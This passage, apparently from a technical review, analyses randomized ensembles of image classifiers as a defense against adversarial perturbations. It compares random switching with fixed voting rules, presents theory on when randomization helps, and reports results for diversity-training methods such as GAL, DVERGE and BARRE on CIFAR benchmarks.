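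Choosing among three models with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 can be the only option that beats the best single model. Suppose that on half of the inputs, one perturbation fools model 1 and another fools models 2 and 3 together, but none fools all three. On the other half, an attacker can't fool model 1 but can fool either model 2 or model 3, though not both at once.

| Odds for models 1, 2 and 3 | Risk on the first half | Risk on the second half | Total risk |
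|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.375 |

No pair of models beats model 1, and neither does switching among all three with equal odds. A defender who tested only pairs would reject this pool, even though the right odds reduce the risk by a quarter.

The number of possible situations for one input grows extremely fast: 5 for two models, 19 for three, 167 for four and 7,580 for five. (Dbouk and Shanbhag list only 12 for three models. They leave out cases such as a perturbation that fools two models while the third is safe, but these add no new corners, so the ten options still stand.) For larger pools, they search for the best odds step by step:

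1. Start with equal odds.
2. Attack every training input, aiming at the pool with its current odds.
3. For each member $i$, calculate $g_i$, the share of the attacked inputs that it gets wrong.
4. Reduce each member's probability by a step size times $g_i$, then move the result to the nearest valid set of odds.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller steps, and keep the best odds found.

This is a subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions that aren't differentiable everywhere. It can't get stuck in a poor local minimum because the pool's risk is convex.

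In the three-model example with equal odds, the attacker fools models 2 and 3 together on the first half of the inputs. If the attacker splits the second half evenly between those two models, the error shares for models 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.75 and 0.75. With a step size of 0.1, the odds move from one third each to about 0.383, 0.308 and 0.308. The risk falls from 0.50 to about 0.46, and further steps bring the odds closer to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

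After $T$ rounds with step sizes $a/t$, the result is within

$$\frac{\|\alpha^{(1)}-\alpha^*\|^2+n\,a^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}1/t^2}{2a\sum_{t=1}^{T}1/t}$$

of the lowest possible risk on the training inputs. Here $\alpha^{(1)}$ and $\alpha^*$ are the first and the best odds. The bound shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly. With five members, it can still be about 0.85 after ten rounds, the number that Dbouk and Shanbhag used at a time during training, even with the most favorable step size. That says almost nothing about a risk between 0 and 1. The guarantee also assumes an attack that always finds the worst perturbation, which nobody has for neural networks.

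The search is still useful in practice. Dbouk and Shanbhag tried it on five MobileNets trained for use as a voting ensemble. The fifth was 33.4% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 39–46% for the others. Choosing among all five with equal probability gave 48.05% accuracy. The search dropped the fifth network and gave the other four equal probability, which raised accuracy to 48.91%.

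A pool of four ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 benefited more. When each model was equally likely to be chosen, the pool was 24.04% accurate, slightly worse than its best member's 24.15%, because two of the others were only about 16% accurate. Choosing better odds raised the pool's accuracy to 25.65%. Unlike MTDeep, this method attacks the pool again each time the odds change, so it can account for perturbations that fool several members at once.

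### One robust model among vulnerable ones

The two-network defense of Pinot and colleagues combined an adversarially trained network with one that an attacker can fool on every input. For a pool of $n$ models in which only the first is robust at all, the general floor becomes

$$\min\Big\{\eta_1,\ \frac1n\Big\}.$$

Such a pool can beat its robust member only if $n$ is larger than $1/\eta_1$. If the robust model has a risk of 0.30, for example, the defender must add at least three vulnerable models. The number of vulnerable models needed grows as the robust model's risk falls, and even enough of them help only if they fail on different perturbations.

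Dbouk and Shanbhag state the condition as $n\ge\lceil1/\eta_1\rceil$ ($1/\eta_1$ rounded up) and write that the defense of Pinot and colleagues violates it. With $n=2$, that is true only when $\eta_1$ is below one half. Pinot and colleagues report 42% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for the adversarially trained network in their main comparison, which is a risk of 0.58. The stronger version in their mixture, at 46%, had a risk of 0.54, so the pool met the condition.

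When $\eta_1$ is above one half, the two-model theorem gives a stricter test. If $\eta_2=1$, switching helps only when $p_1>1-\eta_1$, and $p_1$ can't exceed $\eta_1$. The table applies this test to the pools that Dbouk and Shanbhag built in 2022 with Pinot's method. It lists the first network's risk under PGD and how many of its vulnerable inputs would have to be matching-pennies inputs for switching to help. The per-pixel budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets, and the Euclidean budget was 128/255.

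| Data and network | Risk, per-pixel budget | Needed for a gain | Risk, Euclidean budget | Needed for a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 54.3% | over 84% | 37.6% | Impossible |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 50.8% | over 97% | 33.6% | Impossible |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 51.0% | over 96% | 33.9% | Impossible |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.3% | Impossible | 30.8% | Impossible |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 48.1% | Impossible | 30.1% | Impossible |
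| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 46.5% | Impossible | 31.7% | Impossible |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 77.7% | over 29% | 65.4% | over 53% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 75.7% | over 32% | 52.4% | over 91% |

The measured risks rule out a gain from switching in nine of the 16 cases. In several others, switching could help only if almost every input on which the first network is vulnerable were a matching-pennies input. This condition is much easier to meet on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the first networks are so weak that switching could help even if the second network were vulnerable on every input.

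Under ARC, the pools were still less accurate than their first networks. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20s, the first network was 42.36% accurate alone, while the pool, which chose that network with a probability of about 0.9, was 40.71% accurate. From these figures, the formula gives a matching-pennies share of about 26%, but a gain would have required more than 42%. The lower accuracy of the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet pools implies that they also missed the required share. Changing the switching probabilities would not have made any of these pools more accurate than its first network.

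SVHN is the exception, because there the pool scored 52.01% under ARC and its first network only 49.01%. The theorem rules out a gain of that size. If the second network is vulnerable on every input, an attacker can always fool at least one of the two models, so equal odds can never give more than 50% accuracy. At odds of 0.9 and 0.1, the most the SVHN pool could reach is

$$0.9\times49.01\%+0.1\times50.99\%\approx49.2\%.$$

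ARC must therefore have missed some of the pool's errors.

The same calculation undermines the original result of Pinot and colleagues, who drew the first network with probability 0.8. Suppose their second network was as vulnerable as the ones Dbouk and Shanbhag trained. If the first network had the 42% accuracy from the main comparison, the pool could reach at most $0.8\times42\%+0.2\times58\%=45.2\%$. With the stronger version's 46%, the limit rises to 47.6%, still well below the reported 55%. The choice of 0.8 is also suspect. With two models, a probability of 0.8 cannot beat both 0.5 and 1, so a test in which 0.8 comes out best must be missing successful attacks.

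## Could a fixed combination of the same models do as well?

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved in 2023 that when there are only two classes, some fixed combination of a pool's members is always at least as robust as drawing one of them at random. The best combination isn't always a majority vote, and the result doesn't extend to three or more classes. A fixed combination has to run every member on each query, while random switching runs only one.

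### Majority vote or random draw?

Suppose a pool has five members, each equally likely to be sampled. The attacker looks for the perturbation that fools the most members. The table shows how often the defender gets the right answer, assuming all the fooled members give the same wrong answer.

| Members fooled | Random switching | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% |
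| 2 | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

The vote has a lower adversarial risk than switching when the attacker can fool one or two of the five members, and a higher risk when the attacker can fool three or four. If the attacker can fool two members on every input, switching has a risk of 0.4 and the vote has a risk of zero. If the attacker can fool three members on 60% of inputs and none on the rest, switching has a risk of 0.36 and the vote has a risk of 0.6.

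The vote's risk is at most twice the pool's. The vote fails only where one perturbation fools members that hold at least half of the sampling probability, and on those inputs switching fails at least half the time. If the pool's risk is 0.2, for example, the vote's risk is at most 0.4. This bound is not useful for the CIFAR-10 pools that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained for switching, because those pools had risks of about one half, which makes the bound about 1.

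With more than two classes, the vote has another advantage over a random draw, because the fooled members may disagree. If a perturbation pushes three of the five members into three different wrong classes, the two correct votes still win. An attacker facing a random draw doesn't need the fooled members to agree, since drawing any one of them produces a wrong answer.

### A fixed rule for two classes

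A majority vote is only one way to combine five members. If the classes are 0 and 1, the defender could also answer 1 whenever at least one member does, or only when all five do. There are five such rules, one for each minimum number of votes for class 1, from one to five.

Suppose the correct class is 1 and a perturbation causes two of the five members to misclassify the input. The other three still output 1, so only the rules that require one, two or three votes for class 1 are right. That is three of the five rules, which matches the 60% accuracy of switching. The same match holds for any number of misclassifying members and for inputs of either class. The pool's risk therefore equals the average of the five rules' risks, so at least one rule has a risk no higher than the pool's.

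The argument also works for unequal odds. Let $s(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i f_i(x)$ be the total sampling probability of the members that answer 1. A fixed rule with threshold $\tau$ answers 1 when $s(x)>\tau$. If the correct class is 0, the attacker raises $s$ to the highest value $m$ that the budget allows, and the random draw is wrong with probability $m$. The fixed rule is wrong if $\tau<m$, which is true for a share $m$ of all thresholds between 0 and 1. Inputs of class 1 work the same way in reverse. Averaging over all inputs gives

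$$\eta(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n)=\int_0^1\eta_\tau\,d\tau\ \ge\ \min_\tau\eta_\tau,$$

where $\eta_\tau$ is the risk of the rule with threshold $\tau$. Each rule is a deterministic weighted ensemble, which adds up weighted votes and compares the total with a threshold. With equal odds there are only $n$ different rules to compare, and with unequal odds at most $2^n$.

There are just two rules for combining a pool of two models. The "either" rule answers 1 if at least one member does, and the "both" rule answers 1 only if both do. On a matching-pennies input of class 1, no allowed perturbation makes both members answer 0, so the "either" rule is always right and the "both" rule can always be fooled. For class 0 it is the other way around.

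The earlier example had two models with risks of 0.50 and 0.55, a 20% share of matching-pennies inputs and a pool risk of 0.425. Suppose a single perturbation can fool both models on 25% of inputs, and only one model is vulnerable on another 15%, split evenly between the classes. If the matching-pennies inputs are 12% class 1 and 8% class 0, the "either" rule has a risk of $0.25+0.08+0.075=0.405$ and the "both" rule has a risk of 0.445. Their average is 0.425, as the theorem requires. If the matching-pennies inputs were also split evenly between the classes, both rules would have the same risk as the random draw.

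The theorem doesn't identify the best rule, so the defender has to measure the rules under attack. When each member is equally likely to be chosen, the defender only needs to find, for each input, the largest number of members that a single perturbation can fool. That number determines the result of switching and of every fixed rule. Finding it requires the same difficult search as before, and a weak attack will make some of the rules look better than they are.

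Majority voting can be the worst choice. Suppose the attacker can fool exactly three of five members on every input, and the two classes are equally common. Switching then has a risk of 0.6 and the majority vote has a risk of 1. Each of the other four rules has a risk of 0.5, but only because it always gets one class right and the other wrong. A classifier that always answered 1 would do equally well. The theorem guarantees only that a fixed rule can match the pool, which is little help if the pool is bad.

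### When mixing adds nothing

The threshold argument also shows when a defender has no reason to mix classifiers. Each two-class classifier has a decision region, the set of inputs for which it outputs 1. The "either" rule's region is the union of its members' regions, and the "both" rule's region is their intersection. Other voting rules combine unions and intersections. For example, the region for "at least two of three" is the union of the three pairwise intersections.

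If a family of classifiers contains the union and intersection of any two of its regions, it also contains all of these fixed rules. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that mixing members of such a family can't reduce risk below the best available within it. The earlier spam filters with different thresholds form such a family, because the union of two filters' regions is the stricter filter's region.

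Linear classifiers don't meet this condition, because combining two half-planes usually gives a region with a corner. The same paper describes a small dataset in which one point of class 1 has half the probability and three points of class 0 have a sixth each. The best single linear classifier has a risk of 1/3, and an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4.

A fixed combination does better still. The risks of the "either" and "both" rules average 1/4, and the risk of any fixed classifier on these points is a multiple of 1/6, so one of the two rules has a risk of at most 1/6. That rule isn't linear, so a defender limited to linear classifiers can't use it and benefits from the random draw. A similar limit applies to neural networks of a fixed size, since combining several of them generally produces a larger network.

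### Theories that seem to disagree

Meunier and colleagues made a strong theoretical case for randomization in 2021. They compared two versions of a game between defender and attacker. In one, the defender commits to a classifier and the attacker responds. In the other, the attacker commits to a way of perturbing the data and the defender responds. Going second is an advantage, so the defender's risk is at least as high in the first version, and can be strictly higher if the defender must use a single classifier. They proved that this difference disappears if the defender can draw classifiers at random from the available family.

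Their opening example puts half of the data at 0 on a number line, in the negative class, and a quarter each at −1 and 1, in the positive class. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier answers "positive" below −1/2, and the other answers "positive" above 1/2. Each has a risk of 1 when used alone, but an equal mixture has a risk of 3/4, because the attacker can move the point at 0 in only one direction and so fools only one of the two classifiers there.

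The threshold argument explains this example too. The "either" rule has a risk of 1. The "both" rule never answers "positive", since no point is both below −1/2 and above 1/2, so it is wrong only on the positive half of the data and has a risk of 1/2. The two risks average 3/4, and the "both" rule beats the mixture. Randomness helped here only because the defender was limited to two poor classifiers.

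Other theorems remove that limit. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), Pydi and Jog let the defender in a two-class problem use any measurable decision region, which includes practically any rule that someone could write down. They prove that the game then has an equilibrium in which the defender uses one fixed classifier. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri proved in 2021 that an optimal fixed classifier exists in a similar setting.

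García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, start from an optimal soft classifier, which gives each class a probability. With two classes, applying almost any threshold to these probabilities gives a fixed classifier that is also optimal. This fits the averaging argument, because the thresholded classifiers' average risk can't exceed the optimum and none can have a risk below it, so almost all of them must equal it. For three or more classes, they prove only that an optimal soft classifier exists and point out that fixed classifiers may do worse.

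These results are compatible because they allow the defender different sets of classifiers. Randomizing can help a defender limited to a restricted family of classifiers, but with two classes it doesn't help a defender who can use any measurable classifier. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* reaches the opposite conclusion because it penalizes the attacker for changing inputs.

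### Where three classes change the answer

With three or more classes, a single threshold no longer covers all the possible answers. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) discusses an early example in which the best randomized classifier beats every fixed one. In 2025, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues developed a way to calculate the difference between the best randomized and best fixed classifiers for any finite set of labeled points.

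Two points conflict if they belong to different classes and are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, since the attacker can then move both to the same place. A fixed classifier gives only one answer there, so it can protect at most one of them. A larger group of points from different classes conflicts if the attacker can move all of them to one place. Let $w_i$ be the probability of point $i$, and let $q_i$ be 1 if the classifier gets that point right under every allowed perturbation and 0 if it doesn't. The best possible robust accuracy for a fixed classifier is then

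$$\max_q\sum_i w_i q_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{i\in e}q_i\le 1\ \text{ for every conflicting group } e.$$

This is the set-packing problem: choose the most valuable set of items with at most one from any group. For a randomized classifier, $q_i$ is the probability of a right answer under the worst perturbation, so it can be any number between 0 and 1. The problem then becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

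One of their examples has five equally likely points in a ring, each from a different class and each in conflict only with its two neighbors. A fixed classifier can protect at most two points, because any third would be next to one of them. Its risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can protect every point half the time, for a risk of 1/2.

A pool of two members is enough to achieve this. Wherever the attacker can move two neighboring points to the same place, one member gives the class of the clockwise neighbor and the other gives the class of the counterclockwise neighbor. Each member alone has a risk of 1, since the attacker can push every point toward the side where that member is wrong. But any such push makes only one member wrong, so the pool's risk is 1/2. A vote between the two members ties at each of these places, and however the defender breaks the ties, the result is a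 fixed classifier with a risk of at least 3/5.

The ring needs an odd number of points, because in a ring of four a fixed classifier can protect every other point and also get a risk of 1/2. With only two classes, neighboring points must alternate between the classes, so an odd ring is impossible.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomness can help only if the points contain at least one of three structures:

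- **An odd hole.** This is a ring of five or more points, odd in number, with conflicts only between neighbors.
- **An odd anti-hole.** This reverses the ring, so that each point conflicts with every other point except its two neighbors. With five points it is just another ring, so new cases begin at seven.
- **An uncovered clique.** In this group, every two points conflict, but the attacker can't move the whole group to one place.

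Having one of these structures doesn't guarantee a benefit, because the benefit also depends on how likely each point is. Checking for the structures takes polynomial time, but deciding whether the benefit reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

Randomizing can help much more on the uncovered clique than on the ring. One example has ten equally likely points in ten dimensions, each from its own class and each with a 1 in a different coordinate and 0 elsewhere. With a Euclidean budget of $1/\sqrt2$, the attacker can move any two points to their midpoint but can't bring three together. A fixed classifier can protect only one of the ten points, so its risk is at least 0.9. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes at each midpoint has a risk of 0.5. With $K$ points, the difference is at least $1/2-1/K$,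 which approaches one half as the number of classes grows.

This construction doesn't work for the usual per-pixel budget. The attacker can then move each point anywhere within a box around it, and if every two boxes in a group overlap, they all overlap in one place. Only odd holes and odd anti-holes can then produce a difference. The paper shows that odd holes can still bring the difference arbitrarily close to one half, but its construction needs many points, dimensions and classes.

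These examples show that randomness can be necessary, but they are weak evidence that it is necessary for photographs. With a budget of 8 steps, two images from different classes conflict only if they differ by at most 16 steps at every pixel value. Such pairs are probably rare in CIFAR-10. If a dataset has none, some fixed classifier has an adversarial risk of zero on it. The vulnerability of trained networks would then come from the limits of training, and this theory gives no way to tell whether switching or voting would reduce it more.

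### A vote over draws made in advance

Some defenses, such as those that add fresh noise to a network's weights for every query, don't have a finite list of members to vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make such a defense deterministic. The defender draws the random choices $t$ times before deployment, keeps them, and answers every query with the majority vote of the resulting $t$ classifiers.

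In their setting with two classes, let $\eta$ be the risk of the randomized defense, $N$ the number of perturbations available to the attacker, and $\gamma$ a safety margin between 0 and 1/2. If

$$t=\frac{100}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{N}{\beta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\beta$ the vote's risk is at most

$$\beta+\frac{2\eta}{1-2\gamma}.$$

The proof divides the inputs into two groups. In the first, no perturbation fools the randomized defense with a probability of $1/2-\gamma$ or more, so enough draws will almost certainly produce a correct majority against all $N$ perturbations. The bound counts the second group as errors, and that group's share of the inputs can't exceed $2\eta/(1-2\gamma)$. With $\eta=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the error bound is $0.5+\beta$.

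The required number of draws is far too high for images. With a budget of 8 steps, each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 photograph has up to 17 possible settings, so $N$ can be as large as $17^{3072}$. For $\gamma=0.1$, the formula gives about 87 million draws. A defender with a small pool doesn't need this method, because they can run each model once and weight its vote by its sampling probability.

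Far fewer draws were enough in an experiment on CIFAR-10. Ahmadi and colleagues started from a defense by Dong and Xu that replaces three quarters of the filters in a network's first layer with random ones and draws new filters for each input. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed set of random filters, and took a majority vote. They compared this with a majority vote over 30 fresh draws from the original defense. The table gives accuracies in percent, with a budget of 8/255.

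| Test | 11 networks with fixed filters | 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.03 | 85.80 |
| FGSM | 66.00 | 64.52 |
| PGD | 63.02 | 62.49 |
| AutoAttack | 66.96 | 65.91 |

The fixed version did slightly better in every test, so giving up fresh randomness had no visible disadvantage. But both versions take a vote, so the experiment doesn't compare voting with a single random draw. AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, normally lowers accuracy further than PGD, but here it left accuracy about four points higher. AutoAttack probably didn't work properly against these defenses, and the fixed version's true robust accuracy can't be above 63%.

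### The cost of running every member

The defender can reduce the computation needed for a vote by running the members one at a time. With two classes, a majority vote of five members is settled as soon as three give the same output, so a query needs between three and five evaluations. Under the "either" rule, the defender can stop at the first member that outputs 1, but has to run all the members before returning 0.

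If the defender can run only one evaluation per query, voting isn't possible. The defender can then either switch between models or always use the best one, and switching is better only if the expected matching-penny gap is large enough. A defender with enough compute for five evaluations could also use a single network five times as large, but the theorems don't cover how robust that network would be.

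For a spam or malware filter with only two classes and computation to spare, a fixed rule is the better choice in theory. It can be at least as robust as the random draw, and an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting a failed perturbation. For an image classifier with many classes, either a majority vote or a random draw could be more robust, so the defender has to measure both.

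## Can training make the models fail on different perturbations?

Training can make a perturbation built for one model in a pool much less likely to fool the others, but it has helped far less against perturbations built for the whole pool. BARRE, a training method designed for random switching, raises the robust accuracy of pools of small image networks on CIFAR-10 three to five percentage points above that of a single adversarially trained network. Most of that gain appears even when the defender trains the models independently, without trying to make them different.

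### Four training objectives

Researchers designed the early diversity methods for ensembles that combine their members' outputs and face transfer attacks. A defender can also choose among the same members at random.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalized members whose gradients point in similar directions. For members $a$ and $b$, let $c_{ab}$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients of their losses, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 at right angles. Minimizing the largest cosine directly would be slow, because the maximum isn't a smooth function, so they used a smooth approximation called the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

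$$\text{GAL}=\log\sum_{a<b}\exp(c_{ab}).$$

Training minimizes the members' average loss plus a multiple of the gradient alignment loss (GAL). In one test on CIFAR-10, attackers without access to the defender's five ResNet-20s built perturbations on a separately trained ensemble, with a perturbation budget of 0.03. Under attack, an ordinary ensemble had 10.2% accuracy and the GAL ensemble had 50.0%, but training with GAL lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. Ensemble adversarial training reached 66.5% under attack, and combining it with GAL gave 74.1%.

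Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, worked on the members' second choices instead. A network that is 90% sure a photograph shows a dog spreads the other 10% over the wrong classes. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), takes these leftover probabilities from each member, scales each list to length 1 and rewards lists that differ. The reward is

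$$\alpha\,H(\bar F)+\beta\log\det(M^\top M),$$

where the scaled lists are the columns of $M$. The determinant is 1 when the lists are all at right angles and 0 when two members have the same list. $H(\bar F)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures how uncertain it is. Pang and colleagues prove that ADP needs this term, because without it training pushes every member toward complete certainty in the right class, which leaves no probability to diversify.

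ADP suits a vote better than a random draw, for which any wrong class is an error.

*DVERGE* (2020) builds on the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on fragile features of the data, and trains each member to rely on different ones. Take a photograph $x_s$ of a ship and a photograph $x$ of a dog. The method changes the ship slightly, until an inner layer $h_j$ of member $j$ responds almost as it does to the dog:

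$$\tilde x_j=\arg\min_{\|z-x_s\|\le\epsilon}\ \|h_j(z)-h_j(x)\|^2.$$

Every other member then trains on this altered ship with the label "ship", and learns to ignore the features that misled member $j$. The original objective also included the ordinary loss on clean images, but DVERGE leaves it out in practice, according to *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023). The members start as networks already trained on clean images, and the method picks a new inner layer at random for each pass through the data. Training takes about as much computation as adversarial training, but no member trains on perturbations made against itself.

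*TRS* (2021) adds a penalty for each pair of members that encourages dissimilar gradients and smooth losses. A loss is smooth when its gradient changes slowly as the input changes.

### Why dissimilar gradients aren't enough

Consider five linear models whose boundaries are all a distance $r$ from the input, with the same cosine $c$ between every pair of gradients. To fool $k$ of them at once, an attacker needs a perturbation of length

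$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}.$$

| Models fooled together | $c=0.5$ | $c=0$ | $c=-0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00r$ | $1.00r$ | $1.00r$ |
| 2 | $1.15r$ | $1.41r$ | $1.63r$ |
| 3 | $1.22r$ | $1.73r$ | $2.45r$ |
| 4 | $1.26r$ | $2.00r$ | $4.00r$ |
| 5 | $1.29r$ | $2.24r$ | Never |

The last column shows the best that GAL could achieve. Five unit vectors with an average pairwise cosine of $\bar c$ have a sum whose squared length is $5+20\bar c$. A squared length can't be negative, so the average can't fall below −0.25. Even at −0.25, an attacker with a budget of $4r$ fools four of the five models, and a randomly drawn model is right only 20% of the time.

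GAL changes the angles between the gradients but doesn't move the boundaries away from the input. Without adversarial training, the boundaries are often so close that the budget is many times $r$. GAL may also have little room to change the angles. The 2016 attack by Liu and colleagues fooled all four of its target networks even though their gradients were already nearly at right angles.

The linear estimate of transfer is zero when two members' gradients are at right angles, but it ignores how a neural network's gradient changes as the input moves. If the second member's gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, a step of length $\epsilon$ can raise its loss by up to $\tfrac12\beta\epsilon^2$ more than the estimate. This extra term helps explain the bound on transfer in *TRS*. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag's summary of that bound, low transfer requires both dissimilar gradients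 and smoothness. *LOTOS* (2024), which is also a method for training robust ensembles, reports that TRS outperformed its predecessors.

Even a bound on transfer doesn't protect a pool from an attack aimed at several members at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that training methods such as GAL and TRS can artificially raise a pool's measured accuracy, because dissimilar gradients partly cancel in an averaged attack.

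### What direct attacks did to diverse pools

In 2020, Tramèr and a new group of coauthors broke ADP and twelve other published defenses by tailoring an attack to each one, as Dbouk and Shanbhag recount. One of the others was EMPIR, an ensemble that gets its diversity from storing networks at very low numerical precision. Most of the thirteen had already passed tests against attacks that their designers considered adaptive.

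Dbouk and Shanbhag then tested diversity training under random switching. They took three ResNet-20s that the DVERGE team had trained on CIFAR-10 and selected each with equal probability. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the images perturbed to attack the others, so DVERGE had achieved low transfer, but each failed completely under attacks on itself.

Testing this pool only with attacks on single members would give an accuracy of about $(0+87+87)/3=58\%$. The averaged attack lowered the pool's accuracy to 43.36%, about the same as that of a single adversarially trained ResNet-20. Under ARC, which works through the members one at a time, the pool's accuracy was only 14.88%, compared with 42.36% for a single adversarially trained network.

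ARC's perturbations fooled about 2.6 of the three networks on average. If the networks had shared no weaknesses, the attacker could have fooled only one of them at a time, and the pool would have been right two thirds of the time.

Pools of three ResNet-20s trained with ADP or TRS also did worse under ARC than under the averaged attack. The difference was large for TRS, as it was for DVERGE. In all three pools, each model resisted perturbations made against the other models well but was not robust to those made against itself.

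### BARRE

In 2023 Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed a training method designed for random switching, the Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles (BARRE). It produced the two-member pools whose matching-pennies shares they measured. It works as follows:

1. Train the first network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Add a copy of the latest network to the pool and give all members equal odds.
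3. For each batch of training images, run an averaged attack on the whole pool, including the new member. Train only the new member on the results, with their correct labels.
4. Every ten passes through the data, recalculate the odds. With two or three members, compare the short list of odds that can be optimal. With more, use the step-by-step search.
5. After 100 passes, freeze the new member and return to step 2 until the pool is large enough.

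Step 3 corrects the main weakness of Pinot and colleagues' method, which trained the second network only on perturbations made against the first. BARRE's attack includes the new member, so that member also learns to resist perturbations aimed at itself. BARRE has to balance low risk for each member against a large share of matching-pennies inputs.

Dbouk and Shanbhag tried ARC as the training attack too, since it finds more errors than the averaged attack. The resulting pool was more accurate on clean images and more robust on its training images, but much less robust on new ones. They suspect that the adversarial examples ARC makes during training don't generalize well.

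### How much does diversity add?

A simpler baseline is to train each member separately with ordinary adversarial training, changing only the random starting weights. The table gives accuracies in percent under the strongest version of ARC, with a budget of 8/255. The ResNet-18 pools had four members and the others had five. The last column is the share of BARRE's gain over a single network that the independently trained pool also achieved.

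| Data and network | One network | Independent pool | BARRE pool | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 | 79% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 17.69 | 19.65 | 21.11 | 57% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV1 | 23.45 | 25.74 | 27.53 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.15 | 26.73 | 26.93 | 93% |

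Independent training therefore accounts for more than half of the gain in every case, and for nearly all of it in two. The test sets contain 10,000 images, so BARRE's leads of 0.2 and 0.3 points in those two cases could easily be due to chance. Its lead with ResNet-20s is more convincing. It grew from half a point under the averaged attack to 1.6 points under ARC, whereas gradient masking would have made it shrink.

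The members' own accuracies show why BARRE doesn't gain more. A pool's robust accuracy is the average accuracy of its members plus the expected matching-penny gap. The next table gives both terms for CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

| Network | Training | Average member | Gap | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Independent | 42.08 | 3.69 | 45.77 |
| ResNet-20 | BARRE | 39.82 | 7.53 | 47.35 |
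| MobileNetV1 | Independent | 46.38 | 3.19 | 49.57 |
| MobileNetV1 | BARRE | 42.28 | 7.63 | 49.91 |
| ResNet-18 | Independent | 48.62 | 2.81 | 51.43 |
| ResNet-18 | BARRE | 46.04 | 6.09 | 52.13 |

BARRE roughly doubles the gap, so training can make robust networks fail on different perturbations. But it also makes the average member less robust, which cancels more than half the improvement. Each new ResNet-20 was weaker than the one before, and the fifth had an accuracy of 37.01% on its own.

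The measured risk of the BARRE pool of ResNet-20s is 52.65%, which, like the independent pool's, is far above its theoretical floor (12.6% for BARRE). Pooling reduced the risk below the average member's by about a sixth of the maximum reduction the theory allows.

Adding more independently trained models doesn't help much. In their 2022 experiments, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained eight ResNet-20s separately to resist perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Each was about 62% accurate under attack, and switching among all eight added less than three percentage points.

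### Voting ensembles and larger networks

MRBoost, the training method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, also adds networks one at a time, but for a fixed ensemble that averages their logits. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared it with BARRE using four members each on CIFAR-10. The two methods were almost equally accurate under attack:

| Network | MRBoost, under attack | BARRE, under attack | MRBoost, clean | BARRE, clean |
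|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 46.34 | 46.44 | 76.96 | 75.95 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.36 | 49.38 | 80.14 | 79.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.15 | 52.13 | 85.07 | 83.54 |

The averaged ensemble was 0.6 to 1.5 points more accurate on clean images, but it needed four times as much computation per query. For ResNet-20, that meant 324 million arithmetic operations instead of 81 million.

Averaging logits can also make the pool less robust than its worst member, which random switching can't do. Suppose one linear model gives two inputs scores of 1 and −3, and another gives them −3 and 1, where a positive score is correct. Each model gets one input right. Their average score is −1 on both inputs, so averaging gets both wrong, while a randomly chosen model is right half the time.

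A defender could also spend the extra computation on one larger network. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a single large network can match MRBoost in robustness and computation, which removes much of the reason to use the averaged ensemble. Random switching compares better with larger networks. The BARRE pool of five ResNet-20s was 47.35% accurate under attack, compared with 46.22% for a single MobileNetV1, and used about a quarter of the computation per query. The pool of five MobileNets was 49.91% accurate under attack, compared with 48.72% for a single ResNet-18. On clean images, the larger networks were more accurate, by 2.7 and 1.4 points respectively.

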